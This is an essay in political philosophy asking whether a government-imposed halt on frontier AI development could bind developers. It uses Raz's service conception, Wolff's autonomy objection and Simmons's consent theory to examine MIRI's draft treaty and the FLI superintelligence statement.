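# Autonomy and consent as objections to an imposed halt on AI development

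## What a halt would demand and what authority means

Political authority is the standing that a government or other governing body claims when it gives people orders and expects them to obey. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether any body has this standing and what could give it one. The argument now bears on AI because some researchers and public figures want governments to stop the most advanced development. A *halt* here is a binding order to stop some or all frontier AI development, backed by sanctions or force. The *halting body* is whoever issues the order.

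One defence of a halt draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1939–2022). It holds that developers who obeyed would better follow reasons they already have, such as everyone's reason not to get other people killed, and that they therefore have a duty to obey. Two groups of philosophers reject this inference. Philosophical anarchists think that no state, or no existing state, has a right to obedience, though they need not want to abolish states. Some of them argue that an autonomous person makes the final decision about her actions herself and so cannot defer to anyone's commands. Consent theorists think that only a person's own free consent can place her under another's authority, and that the good results of obeying, however large, never create a duty to obey.

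Suppose the head of an AI laboratory has a large training run under way, the long computation that produces a new model. She has heard the warnings about extinction, her staff have tested for the dangers, and she judges the work safe. She has signed no treaty and promised nothing to anyone. An official then orders her to shut down the run. Her government can make her stop by fining her, cutting the power or taking the chips. Philosophers dispute whether she would do wrong by refusing if she could get away with it, and if so, whether the wrong would lie in the disobedience itself or only in any danger the run carried.

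### Who would order a halt

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, but does not specify who would impose it. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported developing it. The statement launched on 22 October 2025, and its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The text makes public support a condition only for lifting the ban, and does not require anyone's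 agreement, including the developers', to impose it.

A far more detailed proposal came a month later from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body under the Council would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits. The treaty would bind states, each of which would promise to forbid the listed activities on its own territory and punish people who continued them. The laboratory head would not be a party to the treaty or need to sign it, and she would most likely get her order from her own government.

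The draft also allows one country to act alone. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, Article XII would let a member state sabotage the project by cyber attack, seize the chips or destroy the hardware by military force. These measures are a last resort, after sanctions and diplomacy unless time is short, and each use would be reviewed afterwards. The target could be a country that never joined the treaty, or a company inside one. Under this draft, a halting body could therefore be a national government, a treaty organisation or a single powerful state.

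Scher and colleagues admit that no government yet has the political will for such a treaty. They say it would have to compel people because, if registration were voluntary, some chip owners would refuse and even willing countries would suspect one another of hiding hardware. The halt might have to last for decades.

### The four orders

A halt would place quite different demands on the people it affects, and a justification that works for one demand may fail for another. Four orders cover most of these demands.

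The laboratory head is ordered to stop a training run. The draft treaty would ban any run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. The limit is low by recent standards, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as much. Smaller runs, down to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, would need approval, and the technical body could pause one if the model showed worrying abilities. Scher and colleagues would rather limit systems by what they can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this before training, so they limit computation instead. Under Article II of the treaty, if a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the parties must presume that she aims to build superintelligence, even if she has found the run to be safe.

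The next order, to admit inspectors and report chips, would apply to anyone who owns a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to move such clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, which they would update at least every 90 days. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras could monitor the machines around the clock. Before a medium-sized training run could begin, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be in the building and approve it in writing. An owner who does nothing dangerous makes nobody physically safer by reporting her chips, but she gives other people grounds to believe that she is doing nothing dangerous, which they need if they are to stay within the limits themselves.

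A third order would require suppliers to refuse to serve a developer. A chip maker or cloud company may never train a model itself, so any harm it prevents by refusing would have been caused by someone else. Article VI would forbid unauthorised sales of AI chips, with a presumption of denial for buyers outside the coalition. Article VIII would bar states from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research, and would require them to stop people in their territory from carrying it out.

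Finally, a halt, like any standing order, would require people to keep complying even after they came to think it mistaken. Suppose that two years into the halt the laboratory head finds good evidence that the limit is much too strict. This is plausible, since Scher and colleagues describe many of their own numbers as guesses that need further study. Under Article XI, a state may raise a complaint about how another state applies the treaty. The other state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and answer within five days, and the Executive Council can then step in. A laboratory has no such procedure. It could ask the technical body to change which research is restricted, and it could lobby its government, but the limit would apply in the meantime.

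### Three things that "authority" can mean

When people say that a government has authority to order a halt, they may mean any of three things, following the distinctions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, last revised October 2025). The order to stop the training run shows how much the three differ.

A halting body has a *liberty to coerce* if it is justified in issuing and enforcing its orders, whether or not anyone has a duty to obey them. Robert Ladenson defended an account of political authority along these lines in 1980. Suppose a training run is dangerous, and a government with this liberty cuts the power to the data centre. The government does nothing wrong, but its liberty alone does not give the laboratory head a duty to obey, or even to stand aside. She might therefore move the computation to another site without breaking any duty that the order gave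 her. She might still do wrong by endangering people, but that would be wrong even without the order, and it would not be wrong if the run were harmless.

A *power to impose duties*, by contrast, is the ability to put other people under new duties by giving them orders, much as a person puts herself under a new duty by making a promise. When a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers acquire a duty to keep to it and a further duty not to obstruct the police who enforce it. If a halting body has such a power, its order can make a training run of 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP wrong when the same run was permissible the day before, even if the run is no more dangerous.

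Some theorists, including Christopher Morris and William Edmundson, work with a weaker version of authority, on which people have a duty not to interfere with the authority but no duty to obey it. Foreign governments are in roughly this position toward a legitimate state, since they must leave it alone but need not follow its laws. Under this weaker kind of halt, the laboratory head could let her run continue until the inspectors arrived, but she could not keep them out.

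A *right to rule* adds that people owe their obedience to whoever gives the orders. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it includes the liberty and the power, together with a claim against the subjects that they obey. If the halting body has this right and the laboratory head ignores its order, she wrongs the halting body, much as someone who breaks a promise wrongs the person she made it to. If the body lacks this right, she might still break a duty, but wrong only the people her run put at risk. The consent theorist John Simmons and other philosophers see the right to rule as the mark of a higher kind of political community, in which rulers and subjects recognise each other as free and equal.

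A body that imposes a halt could therefore be at liberty to use force without having any right to be obeyed. A state that bombed a foreign data centre to prevent a catastrophe might be justified, even though the engineers there had never been its subjects and had no duty to obey its prior warning. A halt could also create duties that people do not owe to the body imposing it. Proving that a government may shut down a laboratory by force therefore does not show what, if anything, the people in the laboratory owe that government.

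### Orders, advice and threats

Authority in the two stronger senses requires that orders give people a special kind of reason. Advice and threats also give people reasons, but of a different kind, and the difference is easiest to see in the example of the laboratory head.

Suppose nobody orders her to do anything, but a researcher she respects tells her that the run is dangerous. She now has a reason to *believe* that it is. Philosophers call the researcher a theoretical authority, as a doctor is about a diagnosis. If she believes the warning, the danger gives her a reason to stop. If she later learns that the researcher misread the test results, the advice gives her no reason to do anything.

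Now suppose an official threatens her with prison. This time she has a reason to act, but it comes entirely from the penalty. If the official lost the power to punish her, or if she could hide the run, she would no longer have that reason.

A legitimate order is supposed to give its recipient a reason to act without relying on threats or persuasion. In Raz's version of this idea, which Kirby (2017) sets out in *The Service Conception*, the command itself creates the reason, though a threat of punishment can add another. The laboratory head has a reason to stop because a body with authority told her to, even if she is sure that nobody will catch her and doubts that the run is dangerous.

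This makes the reason *content-independent*: it comes from the source of the order, not from the merits of what was ordered. A good test is whether the same source could have given a reason for the opposite action. If the halting body had set its limit at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, she would have had no duty to stop her run of 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. She is bound by whichever limit the body chose. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) illustrates the idea with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member with no opinion about water toys can still have a reason to keep them out, because the club runs better when its board makes such rules. That reason would support many other rules just as well.

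Content-independence has limits. An employee should do a job inefficiently if her manager tells her to, but the manager's say-so does not settle whether she should do something dangerous or immoral. Similarly, a body's order to stop a training run might bind the laboratory head even if its order to publish her employees' medical records would not.

The special reason also does not require her to act from any particular motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state can rightly be content if people do as it directs, whatever their motives. The laboratory head who stops because she fears prison has complied, but the question is whether she also had the special reason to stop.

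### When Raz thinks an order binds

Raz's 2006 article *The Problem of Authority* considers how one person's say-so could give another a duty. He described the difficulty as justifying the subjection of one person's will to another's. He called his answer the *service conception*, because it holds that an authority earns obedience by serving the people it gives orders to. He began from the common thought that authority is a right to rule, but Kirby notes that he explained this right only as an ability to impose or change duties. His account is therefore mainly a theory of when someone has the power to impose duties, and it consists of three theses and a further condition.

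The main test is the *normal justification thesis*, which holds that one person normally has authority over another if the second would follow her own reasons better by accepting the first's orders than by deciding for herself. The laboratory head already has strong reason not to risk killing people. If she would run that risk less often by obeying a limit on computation than by trusting her own safety tests, the halting body passes the test on this matter.

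A halting body could pass the test by knowing more than a developer does, for instance because it sees test results from every laboratory, or by getting everyone to stop together. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused and China did not, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They describe developers who fear catastrophe and race anyway as stuck in a collective action problem. A developer in that position wants everybody to stop. Her own judgement, however good, cannot bring this about, but a common order might.

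Whether an authority has met the test generally depends on the facts, not on either side's opinion. As Kirby explains, Raz thought that a person can have a reason even if she doesn't believe she has it. The laboratory head's confidence in her run therefore does not defeat the order, and the halting body's confidence does not support it.

The *dependence thesis* is that an authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. A halting body would satisfy it by weighing the risk to human life against the value of a laboratory's research, but not by closing the laboratory to protect a rival company. An authority may also take into account considerations that its subjects do not directly share, and Placani gives the needs of a bureaucracy as an example. A halting body might choose a limit on FLOP partly because inspectors can measure it, and that choice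 could still serve the developers' own reasons.

According to the *pre-emption thesis*, a legitimate order replaces some of the subject's other reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Once the order binds the laboratory head, the money she will lose and her team's favourable safety report no longer count as grounds for carrying on, because weighing such things was the halting body's job. Raz compared this to a court's judgment, after which the parties may not argue the same case again. Placani stresses that this effect ends sharply at the limits of the authority's jurisdiction. An order can exclude even very weighty reasons within those limits but none outside them, so an order about training runs does not affect the laboratory head's reasons about whom to hire. She also remains free to act on reasons that support the order, so if she comes to think that the run is dangerous, she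 may stop for that reason.

Under the *independence condition*, authority holds only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Raz valued a person's capacity to shape her own life through her choices of projects and relationships, and on such matters she may have good reason to choose for herself even if someone else would choose better. Getting the decision right seems more important when the question is whether to run a computation that might kill strangers. A halting body that told a young scientist which career to pursue would come much closer to violating the condition. The draft treaty comes close in places, since officials could monitor the employment of people who used to work on restricted research.

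In the same 2006 article, Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because otherwise they could not reliably use it to act better. Scholars dispute how this requirement fits the rest of his account. Kirby finds passages in Raz that point in opposite directions, and Placani doubts that people can usually meet the requirement.

A halt is *service-justified* if its claim to obedience rests on helping the people it orders to stop follow their own reasons better, on a matter where that is more important than deciding for themselves. Its legitimacy can vary between recipients. A chip supplier that doesn't know what its customers are training may follow its own reasons much better by using the halting body's list of forbidden buyers. A laboratory that understands its own system better than any inspector might not do better by obeying, unless the halting body can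 also get its competitors to stop.

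## The autonomy objection: why Wolff rejects all deference to commands

On Raz's account, the laboratory head must obey if obeying would make her better at acting on reasons she already has. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff held that no such gain could give anyone a right to her obedience. He made the case in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), a book about whether any state can be legitimate.

In a preface to the 1998 edition, Wolff traces the book to his own fear of catastrophe in 1960, when he was teaching at Harvard and campaigning against nuclear weapons. One afternoon an argument there turned into a shouting match, and he ended up running down Massachusetts Avenue in an anxiety attack. He retreated into political theory to stay sane and began to ask what gave the state its authority. As he saw it, the government and its clever advisers were putting everyone in danger. The book sold well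 over 100,000 copies in English, although by his account every reviewer thought its argument fatally flawed.

### The argument step by step

Wolff's reasoning has five steps:

1. Authority is the right to command, and with it the right to other people's obedience.
2. To obey is to do something because a particular person said to do it.
3. Anyone who has free will and can reason has a duty to take responsibility for her actions, which means making the final decision about them herself.
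4. A person who obeys leaves the final decision to someone else, and so neglects this duty.
5. Therefore nobody can have a right to her obedience.

Wolff's opening definition treats authority in its most demanding sense, as a right to rule, so that people owe their obedience to whoever has authority over them and not to those whom the obedience protects. But his argument also counts against a mere power to impose duties, because a person who lets an order settle what she must do has given up the final decision, whoever she owes the duty to. It does not count against a liberty to coerce, which requires nobody to obey.

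Wolff takes the duty to take responsibility from Immanuel Kant. People are responsible for what they do because they can choose how to act. They can also reason about their choices, and Wolff infers that they have a continuing obligation to do so, which includes gathering knowledge, examining their motives and predicting results. Someone who does this reaches moral conclusions and treats them as laws she has given herself, which Wolff, following Kant, calls autonomy. An autonomous person may take advice, and she may do what somebody else tells her, but only because she has judged it right. She can still judge wrongly, since Wolff requires only that she try to find out what is right.

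Wolff's argument is strongest on what happens after a person defers. He thinks that people can forfeit their autonomy whenever they like, by resolving to follow orders without asking whether the orders are good, but that they cannot give up responsibility for what they then do. Suppose that a government eager to beat a rival country ordered the laboratory head to *continue* a run that she believed might kill people. The order would not excuse her. If a bad order would not excuse her, it is hard to see how any order could relieve her of having to find out whether it is a bad one.

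Wolff admits that he took an entire ethical theory for granted, and the last step of his argument needs more of that theory than he supplies. Duties can conflict, so obeying may break one duty while another still requires it. Wolff calls autonomy a person's primary obligation, but he also says that a promise to obey creates a real obligation, and that a state founded on its citizens' promises has a right to command them. Such citizens give up their autonomy, in what he calls "voluntary slavery", but the promise binds them. So his argument, if it works, shows only that there can't be a legitimate state whose citizens have all kept their autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts him on this point with consent theorists. But his chapter on democracy shows that he too thought people could bind themselves to obey, though by the end of the book he considers doing so a betrayal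 of oneself.

Critics including John Simmons objected that if promising to obey a state violates autonomy, all promising seems to, since even a promise to help a friend gives the friend some say over what one does. In *Never Trust a Wolff?*, Ward defends Wolff by arguing that someone who promises to help a friend decides how far the promise goes, whereas a state can change its laws after its citizens have promised to obey. Ward borrows an image from Jeffrey Reiman, who wrote a book against Wolff, in which the citizen has promised to play a wild card, an act that somebody else will specify later, whatever its moral character. This is a fair complaint about unlimited obedience, but it is weaker against a halting body, which could raise or lower a limit on computation but could not order a developer to rob a bank.

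### Complying without obeying

Wolff does not recommend general lawbreaking. He imagines himself on a sinking ship whose captain is giving orders for manning the lifeboats, while everyone else obeys the captain because he is the captain. Wolff might decide that he had better do as the captain says, since disobedience would cause harmful confusion. He would then be complying with the command but not obeying it, because the captain's rank plays no part in his decision. He would decide the same way, for the same reasons, if a passenger had started giving orders and people had happened to follow them.

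An anarchist of this kind can follow many laws. When Wolff takes a holiday in Britain, he follows British law, partly out of self-interest and partly because he values order. Back in America he feels he owes his own government something more, but the anarchist tells him that this feeling is purely sentimental and that he should follow American law for the same reasons as British law.

A developer could therefore stop for several reasons that Wolff would accept. She might come to believe that her run is dangerous, or she might fear prison. The order could also change her situation, as the captain's shouting changes the passenger's. If every other laboratory is stopping because of the order, continuing might frighten competitors back into the race, which is a good reason to stop even if her own run is harmless. She would have the same reason if an industry association with no legal powers had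 announced the limit and everyone had kept to it. But Wolff would not accept her stopping just because the government is entitled to decide and has decided.

Much cooperation can rest on this basis, but only while one person's conduct affects other people's. Suppose the laboratory head could finish her run with no chance of discovery, and the run really is safe. No competitor would react to it, so the passenger's reason for following the captain would not apply to her, and Wolff offers her no other reason to stop. A developer who accepted the order as binding would still have one. Complying and obeying therefore lead to different conduct mainly where nobody is watching, and a halt that lasted for decades would probably include many such cases.

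### The exception for unanimous votes

Wolff thinks people can obey only one kind of government without losing their autonomy, a unanimous direct democracy. Every member votes on every law and a single vote against defeats it, so nobody faces a law that she has not willed herself. He offers some nineteenth-century utopian communities and Israeli kibbutzim as plausible examples, but concedes that their consensus eventually dissolves. Ordinary democracies do not qualify, because a representative who votes without instructions is not expressing his constituents' will, and majority rule makes the losing side submit to a law that it rejected.

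The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the laboratory head no vote, so it falls far short of this standard. Giving every developer a vote under a unanimity rule would not fix this, because any developer who wanted to continue could then veto the halt.

The exception is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. The laboratory head may vote for a law in January and think it mistaken in June. If, as Wolff says, people have a duty to weigh the merits of their actions unceasingly, her earlier vote does not settle whether she should obey the law then. The law could bind her only as a promise does, at the expense of her autonomy. Wolff seems to have in mind a citizen who still accepts the law and merely finds it inconvenient.

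Wolff's example of arbitration has a similar problem. The members of a community unanimously adopt principles for settling economic disputes, and an arbitration board later rules against one member. Wolff says that the loser must obey the board whatever it decides, and that he remains autonomous because the principles came from his own will. But the board has to interpret those principles. If the loser is sure that it has misread them, he must act on its judgement against his own. Wolff objects to the same thing when people unanimously agree to accept majority rule.

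If Wolff gives up the exception, no government passes his test. If he keeps it, he must accept that people can stay autonomous while obeying a body they set up together under shared principles, even when they think it has decided a case wrongly. That would make room for a halting body that every developer had helped found, under a safety standard they had all voted for. It would not support a government that imposed a halt on developers who had not voted for any such body or standard.

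By 1998 Wolff was willing to consider that autonomy comes in degrees, so that some compromises with it are better than others. But he still wrote in the new preface that neither the wisdom of a command nor the expertise of its drafters could make it legitimate, and that it could be legitimate only if it was the joint work of the people who must obey it. If he is right, the service justification for a halt fails however well the halting body chooses the limits.

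### Doctors, experts and the duty to decide

Wolff's remarks about his doctor make this strict position difficult to maintain. He thinks it reasonable to place himself in the doctor's hands, even though this commits him to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes and gives up his autonomy where his health is concerned. He even wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable *not* to give up one's autonomy. If giving it up can be reasonable, a duty of autonomy cannot forbid all deference. Elsewhere he describes the duty as an obligation to achieve the highest degree of autonomy possible, which sounds more like a goal than a prohibition.

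If autonomy imposes a strict duty never to defer, a patient who defers to a doctor does wrong, as does a developer who obeys a halt. If autonomy is instead a value, even a very great one, other values can outweigh it, and Wolff's argument shows only that obedience sacrifices something of value. According to Ward's survey of the objections, several early critics complained that Wolff cared about autonomy at the expense of other virtues. Whether the risk of extinction outweighs autonomy is a further question, but Wolff already accepts that ordinary illness can.

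One might also deny that the patient has forfeited any autonomy. Many patients hear a diagnosis, ask about alternatives and agree to a treatment, and they can change doctors if they lose confidence. They use the doctor's word as evidence and make the final decision themselves. The laboratory head could treat an order to stop the same way, as evidence that people who have seen more test results than she has think her run is dangerous. She would then be taking advice, which Wolff allows.

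Wolff is especially strict about moral questions. A responsible person, he writes, learns about her obligations as one mathematician learns from another, by seeing for herself that the argument is valid. She does not simply believe what she is told, as people believe an explorer's accounts of places they cannot see. Under the name of moral testimony, philosophers now discuss whether a person may adopt a moral belief simply on someone else's word.

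An order to stop a training run raises both factual and moral questions. How likely a run of 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is to produce something dangerous is partly a factual question, and a laboratory head may have to rely on others to answer it, especially when rival laboratories hold much of the evidence. How much risk a company may impose on strangers for its research is a moral question, and Wolff would expect her to follow the argument herself. He has a point, because a person who thinks an act wrong only because an official said so cannot explain why it is wrong and may not recognise the next case. But understanding mostly benefits her, while other people may be harmed if she judges badly. If she stands to make a fortune from the run, she has reason to distrust her own sense of acceptable risk. If she also knows of a judge with less at stake and a better record, insisting on her own verdict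 looks more like pride than responsibility. Wolff could reply that she should correct for her bias and think again, though people are often poor at this.

The weakest step in the argument is from taking responsibility to making every final decision oneself. Wolff objects that someone who defers neglects the work of finding out what is right. But she may have done that work earlier, by comparing the halting body's record with her own and concluding that it makes fewer mistakes. In a passage about deciding by lot, Wolff says that the duty of autonomy requires only that a person use all available information when deciding, so a man lost in a forest can pick a path at random and remain autonomous. The halting body's better record is part of the information available to her. Raz's reply to Wolff starts from a similar idea.

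Wolff has a reply. He distinguishes obstacles outside people's control, such as ignorance, from disagreements, which he thinks rational people of good will must be able to resolve without anyone forfeiting autonomy. On this view, a laboratory head who has no way to find out how dangerous her run is might act on the halting body's judgement, but if she has studied the evidence and disagrees, she must not set her own conclusion aside. Even if she decided carefully to defer, she would either examine each later order, and so treat it as advice, or do things whose merits she had never considered. The objection therefore depends largely on whether a person can take responsibility for her actions by choosing a good policy or must do so one action at a time. Wolff assumes the second and builds it into his definition of taking responsibility.

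### Impossible in principle, or merely absent

Simmons called Wolff's view *a priori* philosophical anarchism, because Wolff tries to derive it from the concepts of authority and autonomy, whatever actual governments are like. Simmons himself defends an *a posteriori* kind. He thinks a legitimate state is possible but existing states don't meet the conditions, chiefly because so few people have consented to them. Ward also places Raz in this group, since Raz thinks the laws of an otherwise legitimate state might not bind everyone they address.

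The two views have different implications for the drafters of a halt. If Wolff is right, better procedures and wiser officials could not give the halting body a right to obedience, unless everyone it commanded had voted for its rules or promised away their autonomy. If Simmons is right, the body could in principle gain that right through people's free consent, however hard that would be to get in practice. Simmons also holds that becoming a philosophical anarchist need not change how anyone behaves. Ward thinks this leaves the position with hardly any substance, and prefers Wolff's for that reason.

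The *a posteriori* view has won far more support than Wolff's. Wolff knew of only one philosopher who agreed with him, a graduate student in Australia. Philosophical anarchism in general has since gained widespread acceptance, according to the handbook chapter *Robert Paul Wolff, In Defense of Anarchism*, and the clash he described between autonomy and the state remains central to it. Wolff himself did not hold firmly to the claim of impossibility. In the last chapter he puts the just state in the same category as the round square, but declines to accept that result as final. He argues that a state is only people's habits, beliefs and expectations, so rational people who set private interest aside must be able to form an association in which everyone stays autonomous. By the end of the book he is therefore treating the obstacle as a very great practical one, since no amount of good will could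 produce a round square.

### Wolff's answer to each order

Wolff hoped that a society of anarchists would follow many government directives voluntarily, and he suggested that even the army could be run this way. If too few people volunteered to defend the country, he thought the state should not command them to, because he saw no reason for a nation to survive if its people do not want to defend it. That reasoning applies poorly to a halt on AI development, because a few unwilling developers could endanger everyone who had volunteered to stop.

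On Wolff's view, a laboratory head ordered to stop her training run should examine the evidence herself, including any the halting body will share. She should stop if she finds the run dangerous, or if continuing would lead other laboratories to resume racing. Otherwise she may continue. If she misjudges the danger and continues, she wrongs the people she puts at risk, but she does not wrong the halting body by disobeying it.

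An anarchist developer would usually admit inspectors when ordered to, since other developers need reassurance and a gap in the register would alarm them. But Wolff says that anarchists must judge a government's commands each time before following them. The draft treaty would require her to report on her chips at least every 90 days, and she would have to decide each time whether to comply. Her competitors could rely on those reports only as far as they could predict her judgement.

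A chip supplier ordered to refuse certain buyers is in an easier position, at least if Wolff's remarks about ignorance apply to him. When he cannot find out what a buyer intends, he can use the halting body's list as the best information he has. If he knows that a buyer on the list is harmless, he has no reason to turn that buyer away except the trouble a sale might cause.

Wolff's objection is most damaging to the demand that the laboratory head keep complying with a limit she now thinks is mistaken. Pomona College's *Main points*, a set of teaching notes on Wolff, explains that accepting a state's authority means committing to follow its decisions even when one believes them wrong, which Wolff considers irresponsible. On his view, she may keep to the limit two years into the halt only if she judges that breaking it would do more harm than the mistake does. She would have to reconsider whenever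 the evidence changed, and if she concluded that she ought to break the limit, Wolff would hold that she had a duty to do so.

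## The consent objection: why good results are said to create no duty to obey

Wolff accepted that a promise to obey binds the person who makes it, but he thought she betrayed herself by making it. Consent theorists see nothing wrong with the promise. They think an adult may agree to take orders from someone, and can then owe obedience even to an order she thinks unwise. But they deny that anyone else can impose this duty on her, however many lives her obedience would save.

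### The right not to be placed under orders

The argument goes back to the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, who held that all people have an equal natural right to freedom that no state has to grant. If some adults were naturally subject to other adults' commands, they would not be equally free. Locke concluded that an adult can come under somebody else's political power only by her own consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a modern version to Simmons and the legal philosopher Leslie Green, in which each person has a right not to have duties imposed on her and can waive it only by consenting.

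This right does not free anyone from ordinary moral duties. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, holds that people must refrain from harming others directly and must do their share for the helpless, whether or not they belong to a state. The right protects a person only from duties that exist only because somebody issued an order. A laboratory head who has consented to nothing is still forbidden to kill people, but she has no duty to stay below 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP merely because an official chose that number.

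Consent can lift this protection because it works much like a promise. A person who consents to an authority takes on a duty to follow a range of its orders and gives it the power to add duties within that range later. Locke thought the range has limits, since nobody can empower a government to destroy, enslave or deliberately impoverish its subjects. Simmons adds that people cannot bind themselves to an immoral arrangement. A developer's consent could therefore bind her to a halt only if the halt were morally acceptable, and even an excellent halt would not bind her without her consent.

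This argument depends almost entirely on its first premise, the natural right. In the 1999 article, Simmons calls people's natural freedom a basic and plausible premise, and he supports it mainly by pointing to ordinary dealings in which most people already accept it.

### What counts as consent

On Simmons's account, consent is binding only if it is free and informed, and loyalty cannot replace it. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call a government legitimate if its subjects believe that it is. Simmons objects that a government could then make itself legitimate by indoctrinating people. So even if most developers came to feel they ought to obey the body imposing a halt, that feeling would not give it a right to their obedience.

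Since many developers would decline to sign anything, a defender of the halt might look for *tacit consent*, which a person gives without saying so. If the chair of a board meeting proposes a date, asks for objections and hears none, everyone who kept quiet has agreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons holds that silence or other behaviour counts as consent on four conditions. Everybody must explicitly understand it as consent, it must be clear how and when to give it, giving it must not be difficult, and the consequences of dissenting must not be prohibitive. The board meeting easily satisfies these conditions, because a member who dislikes the date has only to say so.

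Living in a country is a much weaker sign of consent. Governments do not usually ask residents whether they consent or set a time for answering, and people who refuse by leaving often lose their homes and work. David Hume compared the resident to a man who has been carried onto a ship and can escape the captain's orders only by jumping into a stormy sea. The man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard. Under a national halt the laboratory head could at least emigrate, but under a worldwide halt she would have nowhere to go.

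Harry Beran, who defends consent theory, points out that a terrible alternative does not always cancel a commitment. People buy health insurance because they dread being without it, and a soldier who surrenders in return for his life ought to keep his word. This weakens Hume's point about how hard it is to leave, but the soldier announces his surrender, while the resident may never have thought of staying in the country as consent. The same goes for a laboratory head who sends no comments when her government publishes a draft halt. Her silence would count as consent only if everyone had understood that it would, and if objecting would have released her from the halt, but consultations on new laws do not release people who object.

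The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer changes the board meeting example to raise a different problem. In her version, a window washer proposes the date and nobody answers him. The board has agreed to nothing, because he had no standing to ask. A new treaty organisation would be in a similar position if it announced that anyone still running a large data centre next year had accepted its limits.

Locke's defenders argue that where no authority exists yet, anyone may make a proposal, and people may accept it by staying silent, provided that they can object without fear. A halting body could therefore begin with no authority and acquire some by asking. But it would have to exempt anyone who objected, and the developers most eager to continue would be the most likely to object. Critics reply that some people will refuse for selfish or perverse reasons, and some critics add that a refusal has no effect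 when refusing is itself wrong. On Simmons's view, even these refusals count, as long as the person fulfils the duties she already has.

### Doing good and having a right to be obeyed

Simmons separates two judgements about institutions, which he calls *justification* and *legitimacy*. This distinction can be used to answer defenders of the halt, who may think it odd to require consent as well if the halt prevents a catastrophe fairly and with tolerable burdens.

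Justifying a kind of state means showing an anarchist, who doubts that there should be states, that it is morally acceptable and better than any feasible arrangement without a state. A state is legitimate when it has the exclusive right to rule particular people, and it can have this right over one resident but not her neighbour. Simmons thinks that no existing state has it over even a majority of its subjects.

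He compares the state to a business. A company may be efficient and generous, its customers may be delighted, and everyone may be better off because it exists, but this does not entitle it to enrol a stranger and send her a bill. To do that, it must have dealt with her in a way that normally gives one party a claim on another. Doing her an unrequested favour is not enough, since people do not gain a right to direct others by doing them favours.

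Simmons lists Raz among the many philosophers who, in his view, use one argument both to justify a state and to show that it is legitimate. A halt justified by Raz's service conception of authority would rest on an argument of that kind. Raz asks whether obeying would help each person follow the reasons that apply to her, whereas Simmons asks what has happened between her and the people giving the orders. Even when an argument appeals to a person's own interests and values, Simmons writes, she may experience the result as an external and possibly paternalistic constraint.

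He has the same complaint about *hypothetical consent*, the idea that a government is legitimate if reasonable people would accept it. The American philosopher John Rawls made this idea influential. Simmons thinks it gives hypothetical agreement the moral force of an actual choice. He also suspects that its supporters define a reasonable person as someone willing to cooperate politically, which makes a pacifist who rejects all states unreasonable by definition. He says that preferring solitude and independence is not obviously unreasonable. This defence is weaker for the head of a large AI laboratory than for a hermit, because her work may affect everyone, whether or not they cooperate with her.

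On Simmons's preferred version of the view, people who have not joined a good institution still have moral reason not to undermine it, and usually some reason to support it. A laboratory head who thought the halt wise might have reason to speak up for it or fund it without having a duty to obey its inspectors. Similarly, the tens of thousands of signatures on the Future of Life Institute's statement may help show that a halt would be good, but they give nobody a right over a developer who did not sign.

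### Two tests for a body that nobody chose

Two arguments are meant to show that people already rely on the distinction between justification and legitimacy, though it might look like a matter of definition.

The *particularity argument* starts from the widely accepted duty to support just institutions. Many institutions are just, so the duty alone does not tell anyone which to support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Simmons's point with Amnesty International. Membership fees would help to protect human rights, and a person might have excellent reasons to join, but Amnesty may not charge her a fee until she does. She is free to help some other group instead. Simmons adds that a general duty to promote justice or happiness cannot bind someone to pay taxes to her own just state any more than to contribute to a needier one abroad. Living within a state's borders does not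 by itself bind her to support it, since a just state may have neglected some of its residents so badly that they have had no meaningful dealings with it.

Suppose the laboratory head accepts a general duty to help protect people from dangerous AI. One government proposes to limit computation, another proposes to limit what models can do, and a group of companies offers a voluntary pact with independent tests. If her duty is only to help, she can fulfill it by joining the companies' pact or paying for safety research. Officials who order her to comply with their scheme would have to explain why she must support that one in particular.

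The *boundary argument* concerns how far a good institution's authority extends. In a review of Simmons's 2016 book *Boundaries of Authority* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the political philosopher Anna Stilz describes his best-known example. In it, the United States moves its southern border several miles into Mexico, administers justice fairly there and makes the residents American citizens. Most people think the residents have a serious complaint that fair courts and equal citizenship do not answer. Simmons infers that governing people well does not create a right to govern them.

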